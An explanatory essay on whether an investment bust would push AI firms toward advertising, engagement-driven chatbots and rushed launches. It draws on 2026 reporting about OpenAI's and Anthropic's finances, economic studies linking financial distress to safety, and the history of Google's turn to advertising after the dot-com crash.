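# Revenue pressure on AI firms in an investment bust: advertising, engagement and rushed deployment

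## What is the argument, and how short of money are AI firms?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have spent far more than they earned for most of their history. Investors and lenders covered the difference, in growing amounts after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An investment bust would be a sharp and lasting fall in that funding. Surviving firms would have to depend on revenue from customers and advertisers. Some observers expect this to bring more advertising, chatbots built to hold attention, looser rules on use and rushed launches. Others expect a slower race between developers and more care for paying customers.

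### Two arguments from the same starting point

In 2025 Computer Weekly's *Engagement-based advertising models are coming for AI* made the pessimistic case that technology companies are turning to advertising to offset a possible recession in the investment market, and that without oversight they may exploit their users badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that while models kept improving the rational thing was to "run the loss for quite a while". A company can do that only as long as somebody else funds the loss. Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of attention-driven design, told the magazine he expects the race for monetization to become "more vicious and more hidden" once growth slows.

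The pressure argument has four steps. First, capital becomes scarce. Second, firms have to show revenue soon, either to pay their bills or to persuade the remaining investors. Third, managers pick whatever brings in money fastest, which may mean ads, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner), customers whom stricter usage rules would have turned away, or a launch ahead of a rival's. Fourth, these sources bring in more money when the design is worse for the user or the testing is shorter. For instance, a chatbot funded by ads earns more from people who stay longer and disclose more.

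The magazine's own precedent only partly fits the argument. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, kept ads out of its messaging service WhatsApp for over a decade before allowing them in June 2025, after which its shares rose 2.5%. But Meta was raising money for an AI expansion during a boom. Firms evidently turn to advertising when capital is plentiful too, so a new ad business does not by itself show that a shortage of capital caused it.

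The opposing case, the slowdown argument, is also a chain. With less capital, developers buy fewer chips and train fewer and smaller models. Capabilities then advance more slowly and the hype fades. A firm loses less by waiting a month to finish its tests, because its rivals are short of money too. Its managers focus on paying customers, many of them businesses that will leave a supplier whose product leaks data or fails at work. Some people would welcome a bust for other reasons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, the labor economist Ron Hetrick hopes for a quick end to the boom because, he says, AI has starved other industries of investment.

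Both sides assume that capital is scarce. They disagree about whether additional revenue will come from advertisers or business customers, and about whether all developers will be short of money at the same time. If one firm is short while its rivals are rich, the race does not ease, and the poorer firm has more reason to hurry.

No single body of evidence covers either argument from end to end:

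| Link | Evidence that can test it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capital becomes scarce | Funding rounds, share sales, credit ratings, cash burn | What managers do about it |
| Scarcity makes firms take less care | Studies of companies in financial distress | Whether AI firms resemble airlines or manufacturers |
| The need for revenue leads to ads and engagement | Google after 2000, Facebook after 2012 | Other causes at work in the same years |
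| Ads and engagement harm users | Experiments on chatbots, effects of training for attention | Why a firm chose that design |
| Less money slows the race | Spending on training, timing of launches | What happens when only some firms are short |
| Paying customers reward safety | Contracts and purchasing decisions | Harm to people who are not customers |

AI firms' companion products, usage rules and launch schedules bear on several links in the argument. They are the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to attribute to financial pressure, because firms rarely publish their reasons.

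### How to read the finances

Press coverage relies mainly on three informal terms. A *run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The starting period may be a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). For its run rate, OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by ot.gr, a Greek business site. *Cash burn* is the amount by which a firm's spending exceeds the cash it takes in over a period. *Runway* is how long the firm's cash will last at the current burn, so a firm with $100 million that burns $40 million a year has two and a half years.

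Frontier developers need outside capital because they pay for chips, data centers and researchers well before a model earns anything, and they have to start paying for the next model while they are still selling the last one. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to a leaked audited statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing capacity ("compute").

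A company's loss can be larger than its cash burn, because some costs, such as shares given to employees, use up no cash. OpenAI burned only $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information.

### OpenAI: a stall with a large cushion

OpenAI's sales stalled late in 2026 after very fast growth, but they did not collapse. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended November with an annualized revenue run rate of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal target, which NDTV Profit puts at around $62 billion. The Journal's sources partly blame a cool reception for the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. For the whole year, OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion, about 16% more than it had forecast earlier, 杨 reports.

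In late September the press put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, but on October 8 Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave a figure of $50 billion. *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to compare OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, and OpenAI does not. The higher figure added such sales to OpenAI's total. According to Financial Times reporting in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, a press figure of $40 billion for August also included them, so it can't be compared with the $50 billion figure to measure growth.

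The episode also changes how Anthropic and OpenAI compare. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That implies about $71 billion at the end of September, level with OpenAI's figure on the more generous count, though nobody outside the companies has checked that the two counts match. The firms differ more clearly in their recent growth, since Anthropic added $10 billion in October while OpenAI's rate barely moved in two months.

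The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than the $25 billion forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. According to 杨's summary, most of the money goes to compute contracts and hardware, including a chip of OpenAI's own design.

Even so, OpenAI is not about to run out of money. It reports that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last almost three years at $45 billion a year. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) relays a more cautious figure from The Information of over $100 billion in cash, which would last a little over two years.

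The weak point in OpenAI's runway is its revenue forecast. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) also reports that the company expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If revenue is treated as cash received, that figure and a burn of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion. If revenue instead stayed at November's annual rate of $50 billion and spending followed the plan, the burn would be about $95 billion, which would use up most of the cushion in a single year. OpenAI has also committed to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. It could presumably renegotiate or delay some of this, but it still needs revenue to grow quickly, even with $130 billion in hand.

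Investors have already asked for better terms. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that at the end of October OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its expected valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A first installment of $11 billion came in, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, but in early December the company was still struggling to raise the rest. It plans to go public in 2027, and a flat run rate may put buyers off. The second link of the pressure argument therefore applies to OpenAI in a mild form, because the company has to convince investors but does not yet have to survive without them.

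OpenAI's responses so far are mixed. It is expanding ads in ChatGPT, now at a run rate of $3 billion. Jin notes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that it has also cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. Those cuts don't harm users.

### Four ways to state a loss

Headlines about AI firms mix several measures of loss, and the differences run to tens of billions of dollars.

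| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result (omits items the firm selects; for OpenAI, stock pay) | −$10.9 billion, third quarter of 2026 | +$1.6 billion, first half of 2026 | Jin; Anthropic's prospectus |
| Operating result, unadjusted | −$13.5 billion, third quarter of 2026 | −$567 million, third quarter of 2026 | Fakti.bg |
| Net result, unadjusted | −$60.4 billion, 2025 | −$80.7 billion, first half of 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors; Anthropic's prospectus |
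| Cash flow | −$45 billion, forecast for 2026 | +$2.6 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 杨 |

*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, attributes the difference between OpenAI's unadjusted operating loss of $13.5 billion and its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion to $2.6 billion of stock pay in the quarter. Jin's article compares the adjusted loss with Anthropic's $567 million, which makes OpenAI look somewhat better than the fairer, unadjusted figure would. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, so it lost more than it took in by either measure, though its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter.

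Anthropic's six-month net loss of $80.7 billion, by contrast, overstates how short of money it is. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to a non-cash charge. Anthropic had issued notes and similar instruments that convert into shares, and their value rose because the company's valuation did. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

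### A tightening that hits firms unequally

By early December 2026 capital had become scarcer for AI firms, and some were hit harder than others, but it was not a bust. The best evidence is that Anthropic, which sells heavily to businesses, carried out the largest stock-market flotation on record during this period. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above the range it had marketed, and raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private placement, Khaleej Times reports. OpenAI was having trouble filling a round less than a fifth that size.

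Investors became more cautious even about Anthropic. Prospective buyers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion in early October but only $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options. The shares fell below $83 after the debut but were trading 45% above that price by December 4. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports that Anthropic owes at least $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum payments for computing and infrastructure through June 2030, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its total commitments at $441 billion. If its growth stopped, Anthropic would face much the same problem as OpenAI.

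Meta has a large advertising business but still cannot cover its AI spending from it. On October 30, the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative but kept its rating at AA-. Ma reports that the forecasts behind the warning put capital spending at $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027, with free operating cash flow of minus $22 billion and then minus $71 billion. S&P also judged that Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its peers, because they rent out data centers. S&P expects Meta to seek income from better advertising tools and new AI apps, but could not tell when that income would outweigh the costs. Meta disputes the assessment.

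Share prices fell hard in the same weeks. The Nasdaq had its worst November since 2008 and the technology sector of the S&P 500 lost almost 10%, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind the boom, lost 25.5%, but its chief executive resigned over a personal scandal and returned within that month, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to doubts about AI. Large technology firms were still raising or planning to raise money during the selloff. In the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in new equity.

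## Does financial distress make firms cut quality and safety?

The pressure argument assumes that managers who run short of money take less care. Frontier developers have grown during a boom, so their own history offers little evidence of this. Most of what economists know comes from studies of airlines, supermarkets, factories and mines, which mostly find modest declines in quality or safety when money is tight. Whether the same would happen at an AI company depends on what causes these declines. One of the usual explanations requires debt, and companies such as OpenAI have relied heavily on selling shares.

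### Why a firm short of money might take less care

The best-known explanation is risk-shifting, which means taking gambles whose gains go to a firm's owners and whose losses fall largely on others. This is possible because of limited liability, which means shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its unpaid debts. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) used risk-shifting to explain why nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would favor investments with a very high payoff even if they would probably fail, since he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

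In a hypothetical example, a firm owes its lenders $80 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to return $100 million, leaving $20 million for the owner. The other returns $200 million or nothing, with equal odds, so its average return is also $100 million. But with the risky project, the owner gets $120 million half the time, or $60 million on average, while the lenders' average falls from $80 million to $40 million. The gamble creates no value and moves an average of $40 million from the lenders to the owner. If the firm owed only $10 million, the same gamble would raise the owner's average return by just $5 million, so the owner is most tempted to gamble when the firm owes nearly everything it is worth.

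Lenders can anticipate this and refuse the loan, charge more for it or pay to monitor the borrower. Managers may not want to gamble either, because they will need another job if the company fails. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) showed in a theoretical model that managers who want to build a reputation favor relatively safe projects, which brings their interests closer to those of lenders even though shareholders hire and fire them.

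A second explanation concerns the firm's reputation. Maintaining a reputation for quality costs money now and brings it back later through repeat business and higher prices. Cutting quality saves money at once and loses customers only as they find out, so a firm that badly needs cash may do it. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promise of quality less believable and so reduce the firm's value.

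They also found that debt may make the promise more believable if the firm's assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. One possible reason is that an owner has less to gain from cheating customers, closing the firm and selling its assets if lenders would take the proceeds. This exception probably matters little for an AI developer that rents much of its computing capacity and whose models soon fall behind newer ones.

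The third explanation applies even to firms that have no debt and no intention to cheat. A firm with nine months of cash left won't benefit from a safety program that pays off in two years unless it raises more money first. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that such a firm may turn down even spending that would more than repay its cost, because it has to save cash. Safety is easy to cut because the benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the value of prevention. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

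### An illustrative launch decision

A short runway can reverse an AI company's decision about testing. In a hypothetical case, a company will be worth $10 billion if it survives and nothing if it does not. It can test its new model before launch, or it can hurry and accept a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the company.

With ample capital, the company survives 95% of the time if it tests first, and 98% of the time if it hurries and has no accident. With scarce capital, those chances fall to 30% and 60%. Delaying release to test is then dangerous because the money may run out before the model brings in revenue.

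| | Test first | Hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Ample capital | 95% × $10 billion = $9.5 billion | 90% × 98% × $10 billion = $8.8 billion |
| Scarce capital | 30% × $10 billion = $3 billion | 90% × 60% × $10 billion = $5.4 billion |

The same owners, with the same product and the same risk of an accident, should test in the first case and hurry in the second. They don't have to be reckless to hurry. In this example, the company has no debt, and its owners bear the full loss of its value if the accident happens.

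Let *t* be the chance of survival after testing, *h* the chance after hurrying without an accident, and *p* the chance of an accident. Hurrying gives the better chance of survival when (1 − *p*) × *h* is greater than *t*, which means *p* must be below 1 − *t*/*h*. That limit is about 3% when capital is ample and 50% when it is scarce, so owners short of capital would hurry even if the chance of an accident were just under 50%.

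The limit depends only on the ratio between the two survival chances. If a bust halved both of the original chances, to 47.5% and 49%, the limit would still be 3% and testing would still be the better choice. Being close to failure therefore doesn't justify hurrying unless an early launch substantially improves the odds of survival, for instance by bringing in revenue the company can't do without or persuading investors to put in more. The argument that a bust will make developers careless depends on that improvement, which is less plausible for a model that would earn little in its first months.

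If hurrying damaged the company's reputation and lost it customers, the company would be worth less than $10 billion if it survived. But when capital is scarce, that value would have to fall below about $5.6 billion before testing became the better choice again.

The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the accident also did $30 billion of damage to people who neither own the company nor use its products. Hurrying would then cost them $3 billion on average and gain the owners $2.4 billion, but the four values in the table would stay the same. A court could order the company to pay, but the accident would have destroyed it, leaving nothing to collect. The outsiders are much like Jensen and Meckling's lenders, except that they never agreed to take the risk and cannot charge for it. Even with ample capital, the company tests only to protect its own $10 billion.

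### Airlines and supermarkets

Airlines are well suited to testing whether financial distress makes firms cut safety, because they differ in profitability and must report their accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted events that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and compared them with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin meant that the cost of an accident could not reduce the profit figure used to explain it. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

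An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, had an accident rate about 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This first estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. That is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that good managers make airlines both more profitable and safer.

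The link was strongest among the smaller carriers in Rose's sample, and she found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. The accident data were too limited to establish that the groups differed, so she also looked at incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Incidents are hazardous events that cause no serious harm or damage. Each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small carriers, but among the largest, reported incidents rose with profits. Rose warns that airlines may differ in how fully they report incidents, which makes the incident results harder to trust.

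According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, Phillips and Sertsios found in 2013 that airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and have fewer on-time arrivals. Distress evidently affects quality that customers notice immediately, such as baggage handling, as well as precautions they can't see.

Supermarkets are a clearer example of firms sacrificing future customers to get cash now. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty*, measured quality by whether products were on the shelf, using data from the US consumer price index. Government employees record the prices of particular items in shops every month, so they also find out when one is missing. Stores that took on heavy debt ran out of items 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011), an account of the research from Matsa's own business school. Its main example is Safeway, which borrowed heavily in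 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. That saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million, because regular customers who can't find what they want eventually shop elsewhere.

Safeway's owners may still have come out ahead, since Matsa thinks firms accept such losses to get other benefits from borrowing. Competition, by contrast, can improve quality. Matsa's *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) found that competition from Wal-Mart cut stock-outs by about a third, which he attributes to the risk that shoppers would switch stores. That risk only motivates firms if customers can judge quality, and chatbot users can't tell whether a developer skipped a month of tests as easily as shoppers can see an empty shelf.

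### Workplace injuries and the role of cash

The largest of these studies covers many industries. Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. The data cover 25,380 workplaces, but many appear only once, so they could follow 7,918 over time. In the year after a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% above the average rate, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries did not rise in the years before debt did, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt.

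Cash gave a weaker result at first. Companies with more of it had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore turned to three events that changed how much money some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with such profits a windfall.
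- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due were suddenly short of cash.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Oil producers could spend the extra money at their other businesses, and the researchers looked only at workplaces outside oil extraction.

The study compared each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one. The three tests gave broadly consistent results, with injuries falling when a company had more money and rising when it had less, especially if it was already in debt. A typical increase in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test rests on the least evidence, with 150 affected workplaces belonging to only 19 companies, and none of the three is a true experiment. But for another explanation to hold, the same pattern would have to have arisen by coincidence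 in three unrelated episodes.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth less, by about 6.1% for a typical difference in the rate. If the injuries themselves lower a company's value, cutting safety often hurts owners as well as workers. That would suggest firms do it more because they need cash now than because exploiting workers is profitable.

Lenders can add to the pressure directly. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum level of earnings. If a borrower breaks one, its lenders gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for rank-and-file employees gets worse after a breach, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. Debt also seems to affect finished products. In a 2014 working paper that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, Kini, Shenoy and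 Subramaniam found that companies with more debt are more likely to have to recall a product.

### Evidence against a simple distress story

Filer and Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a firm can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. They concede that Filer and Golbe's result is reasonable in theory, because a threat to a firm's survival can force it to run efficiently, and an efficient plant may be safer.

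Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and concluded that they are safest when their finances are either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal. This suggests that the risk is greatest when a small saving could secure a profit target, although Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern because it assumed that more profit always moves the accident rate in one direction. If Madsen is right, a company about to meet the target it promised investors deserves more suspicion than one that has clearly missed it.

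Firms can also neglect safety when business is good, as mining shows. When metal prices rise, a mine has more money to spend on safety, but it also loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of production. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines. Shocks that gave the mines more cash without making their output more valuable reduced injuries.

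This result is the most useful one for thinking about a bust because it separates two effects that the pressure argument tends to combine. A fall in funding leaves less money for safety, while a fall in demand reduces the sales a firm loses by slowing down. If investors and customers lose interest at the same time, these effects work against each other, and in mining the effect of demand was generally stronger. The bad combination is scarce capital and strong demand, because a developer then has less to spend on testing and still loses as much by waiting.

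### What carries over to AI developers

Risk-shifting in its original form applies least well to startups funded by venture capital. Both it and the finding about covenants depend on lenders who can lose their money. These startups have mostly sold shares, so when they fail the shareholders lose their own investment. But venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before founders and employees when a company is sold or closed. If a sale would bring in no more than these investors are owed, founders have little left to lose and may be tempted to gamble.

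The huge compute contracts Anthropic and OpenAI have signed resemble debt, because a supplier waiting for payment has some of the same worries as a bank. But the developer has yet to receive the computing these contracts pay for, so it can try to delay or resell some of it. A borrower can't do that with a loan it has already spent. The contracts are better seen as a reason cash could run out quickly than as proof that AI companies will behave like the indebted owner in Jensen and Meckling's example.

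The effect of cash is more relevant. The three events Cohn and Wardlaw studied changed how much money companies had to spend, and an unprofitable startup that is running out of cash has the same problem even if it has never borrowed. The comparison is still imperfect, because the effect was stronger in companies with more debt and because it concerns a different sort of precaution. Factories and airlines spend money on maintenance, equipment and training to stay safe, but much of what an AI developer needs for testing is probably time. None of these studies measured whether companies in distress release products earlier, so the launch example above is supported only by reasoning, and what AI firms have done is a better test of it.

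Rose's results suggest that we should worry more about small firms than about OpenAI, which has large cash reserves. A companion-app company with a few months of cash seems more like the smaller airlines in her study. However, she could not tell why the largest airlines were different. They may have found it easier to raise money, which would also protect a rich AI developer. Or the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more closely, and no agency inspects AI developers that closely.

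The effects are also modest. Most estimates lie between 5% and 12%, and they describe fairly common mishaps such as a fall at work or an empty shelf. They are weak evidence about the rare accident that destroys a company and harms thousands of people outside it. Rose estimated a larger effect for fatal accidents alone, but much less precisely, because the average airline in her data had one only about every six years.

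## Did the dot-com bust turn Google to behavioral advertising?

Studies of airlines and factories can show whether firms short of money take less care, but they reveal little about which new sources of revenue such firms choose. Google is the best-known precedent for that choice. It was a young, unprofitable search company when the dot-com bubble burst in the spring of 2000, and within two years advertising brought in over 90% of its revenue. It later became a leader in behavioral advertising, which means choosing ads by what a company has recorded or inferred about a person, rather than only by the page or search query. In *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff (2019) credits Google with inventing a new form of capitalism based on such records and blames the crash for pushing it to do so. Google's accounts are better evidence that the crash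 pushed it toward advertising than that the crash pushed it to use personal data.

### From a warning to a business

Before they founded Google, Brin and Page (1998) predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that search engines funded by ads would favor advertisers over users. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. A search engine that took money from phone companies would have had trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search, and a better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary. Both examples concern biased search results, and Brin and Page did not discuss the tracking of users.

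At first Google earned money by licensing its search engine to other websites. It announced a $25 million investment from two venture capital firms in 1999, but its revenue that year was $220,000, according to Google's *Form S-1* (2004), the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public. It introduced text ads in the first quarter of 2000, chose them by the user's search query and charged advertisers each time an ad appeared. In the last quarter of that year, it added AdWords, a self-service version for smaller advertisers.

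| Year | Revenue | Net result | Cash and short-term investments at year end | Change in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.2 million | −$6.1 million | $20.0 million | None |
| 2000 | $19.1 million | −$14.7 million | $19.1 million | First text ads; AdWords |
| 2001 | $86.4 million | +$7.0 million | $33.6 million | None listed |
| 2002 | $347.8 million | +$99.7 million | $146.3 million | AdWords charges only for clicks |
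| 2003 | $961.9 million | +$105.6 million | $334.7 million | Ads matched to the content of other companies' web pages |

Google's first ads came too early for the bust to have caused them. The company must have prepared them while money was still plentiful. It was also following its industry, since in 1998 Brin and Page had called advertising the predominant business model for search engines.

The crash made Google's position more dangerous. Matthew Crain's history of online advertising, *Profit over Privacy* (2021), recounts that the Nasdaq index halved within a year and that advertising rates fell steeply. If Google's loss in 2000 is a rough guide to its cash burn, its cash at the end of that year would have lasted about 16 months. Licensing and similar sales could not have closed the gap, since they brought in $19.5 million in 2001, about a quarter of that year's costs. Zuboff argues that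 charging people for searches would also have been risky. Without ads, Google would have had to shrink a great deal or find more investors.

It is less clear how hard those investors pushed. Zuboff, writing in New Labor Forum, describes mounting pressure from them in 2001. In their S-1 letter, the founders call them patient, but they were explaining why Google did not go public sooner, and investors find it easier to wait once a company makes money. The accounts are better evidence. Shareholders' equity rose by $7.2 million in 2000 despite the loss, which implies that Google issued roughly $19 million of new shares. Someone was therefore still willing to back the company that year, though perhaps only before the crash.

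Whatever pressure Google faced, it did not adopt the practice its founders had most feared. According to the S-1, some competitors charged websites for a place in their search indexes, but Google did not. It also labeled its ads and kept them separate from the search results.

### How the click auction works

In the first quarter of 2002, AdWords began charging advertisers only when somebody clicked. Previously, an ad that nobody clicked had earned Google as much as a popular one sold at the same rate. Now it earned nothing, so Google needed to know how likely people were to click on each ad.

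The expected revenue from showing an ad once is the price of a click multiplied by the chance of a click. Google ranked ads by the most an advertiser was willing to pay per click, the ad's click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) and other signs of relevance. A simplified version multiplies the bid by the expected click rate. Suppose two camera shops want to appear above the results for the same query:

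| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Score per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $1.00 | 1% | 10 clicks × $1.00 = $10 |
| Shop B | $0.40 | 4% | 40 clicks × $0.40 = $16 |

Shop B gets the top position even though it bids less than half as much. It pays less than its full bid because Google lowered the price to the minimum an advertiser needed to keep its position. To stay ahead of Shop A's score of $10, Shop B must pay slightly more than 25 cents for each of its 40 clicks. At 26 cents a click, Google earns $10.40 per 1,000 showings. If Google ranked by bid alone, Shop A would come first and pay 41 cents a click, one cent more than Shop B's bid. Google would then earn $4.10 from Shop A's 10 clicks.

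The S-1 argues that this system suits everyone, because an advertiser can't buy the best position for an ad that nobody wants. That is mostly fair, although people also click on misleading ads. Google attributes part of its 2002 revenue growth to the new pricing, which attracted many more advertisers.

Behavioral records become valuable because they help predict which ads people will click, and better predictions raise revenue. The simplest prediction requires only a count of how often people who type a given query click on a given ad, which Google can make without knowing anything else about them. But when a query is ambiguous, a person's history helps predict which ad they will click.

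Suppose 1,000 people search for "jaguar". Half want the car and half the animal. A car dealer and a wildlife park each bid $1 per click. Of the people shown an ad, 4% of those interested in its subject click on it, and nobody else does. If Google knows only the query, it can expect 2% of people to click on whichever ad it shows, and it can earn at most $20. If it can also tell from browsing records what each person wants, it can show everyone the right ad and earn up to $40.

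Google would collect that extra money only if several advertisers competed for each group. If the dealer were the only bidder for car enthusiasts, the discount would cut its price to the minimum, five cents in 2004. Personal records are therefore worth most to a company that already has many advertisers, as Google did once AdWords took off.

### Zuboff's account of the turn

Zuboff's argument starts with the records that every search leaves, such as spelling, click patterns, location and the time spent on a page. At first Google used them to improve its search results and build features such as spell check. In this arrangement, which Zuboff calls the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle", users got a better service in return for their data, but Google had nothing to sell.

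In Zuboff's account, as Rob Lucas summarizes it in *The Surveillance Business*, venture capitalists eager for returns after the crash forced Google to start using some of these records to target ads. Zuboff uses the term "behavioral surplus" for the records a company takes beyond what it needs to improve its service. She calls the resulting system "surveillance capitalism", in which companies turn records of people's behavior into predictions and sell them to other businesses.

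This account claims both that the bust made Google depend on advertising and that it made Google use personal data to choose the ads. The first claim is plausible at least in part, since Google had little time before its money ran out. The second is harder to reconcile with what other companies did before the crash and what Google did after it.

### DoubleClick and other survivors

During the boom, DoubleClick, the leading online advertising network of the 1990s, was already using records of people's online activity to choose the banner ads it placed on other companies' websites. In 1999 it bought Abacus Direct, which held records of purchases from mail-order catalogs, and planned to link its own browsing records to people's names. It shelved the plan in March 2000 after a public outcry. A shortage of capital can't explain the plan, because investors were then eager to fund such companies.

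According to Crain, two-thirds of DoubleClick's clients went bankrupt or cut their advertising budgets in the crash. DoubleClick kept its business model, delivered more targeted banners in both 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash, and made a profit for the first time. One industry observer at the time expected ads to become extremely targeted because "every cent has to count". A bust can encourage targeting even if the company selling the ads has enough money, because advertisers want less waste when their own budgets shrink.

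Google responded to the same crash with what Crain calls contextual advertising, in which the query or page determines the ad. Somebody planning a trip to Yellowstone might see ads for nearby campsites. This was more successful than DoubleClick's approach. Search ads soon accounted for over 40% of spending on web advertising, while the share of targeted banners fell from more than half to around 30%. Amazon, which had goods to sell, cut jobs and costs and reported its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2001.

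All three companies survived the bust, but only DoubleClick relied on profiling people for ads. Each company's existing business explains its response better than the crash does. DoubleClick had a tracking network, Google had users who typed in what they wanted, and Amazon had paying customers. The comparison also shows that the most intrusive option was not necessarily the most profitable, even when money was tight.

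### Interest-based ads in 2009

Google began offering ads based on people's browsing across the web in March 2009. In Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009), the vice president Susan Wojcicki wrote that Google would assign interests such as gardening or pets to a browser based on the sites its user visited. Until then, she wrote, Google had chosen ads based mainly on people's interests at that moment. Google (2009) promised advertising agencies in a post the same day that they could reach people by interest whatever those people were reading.

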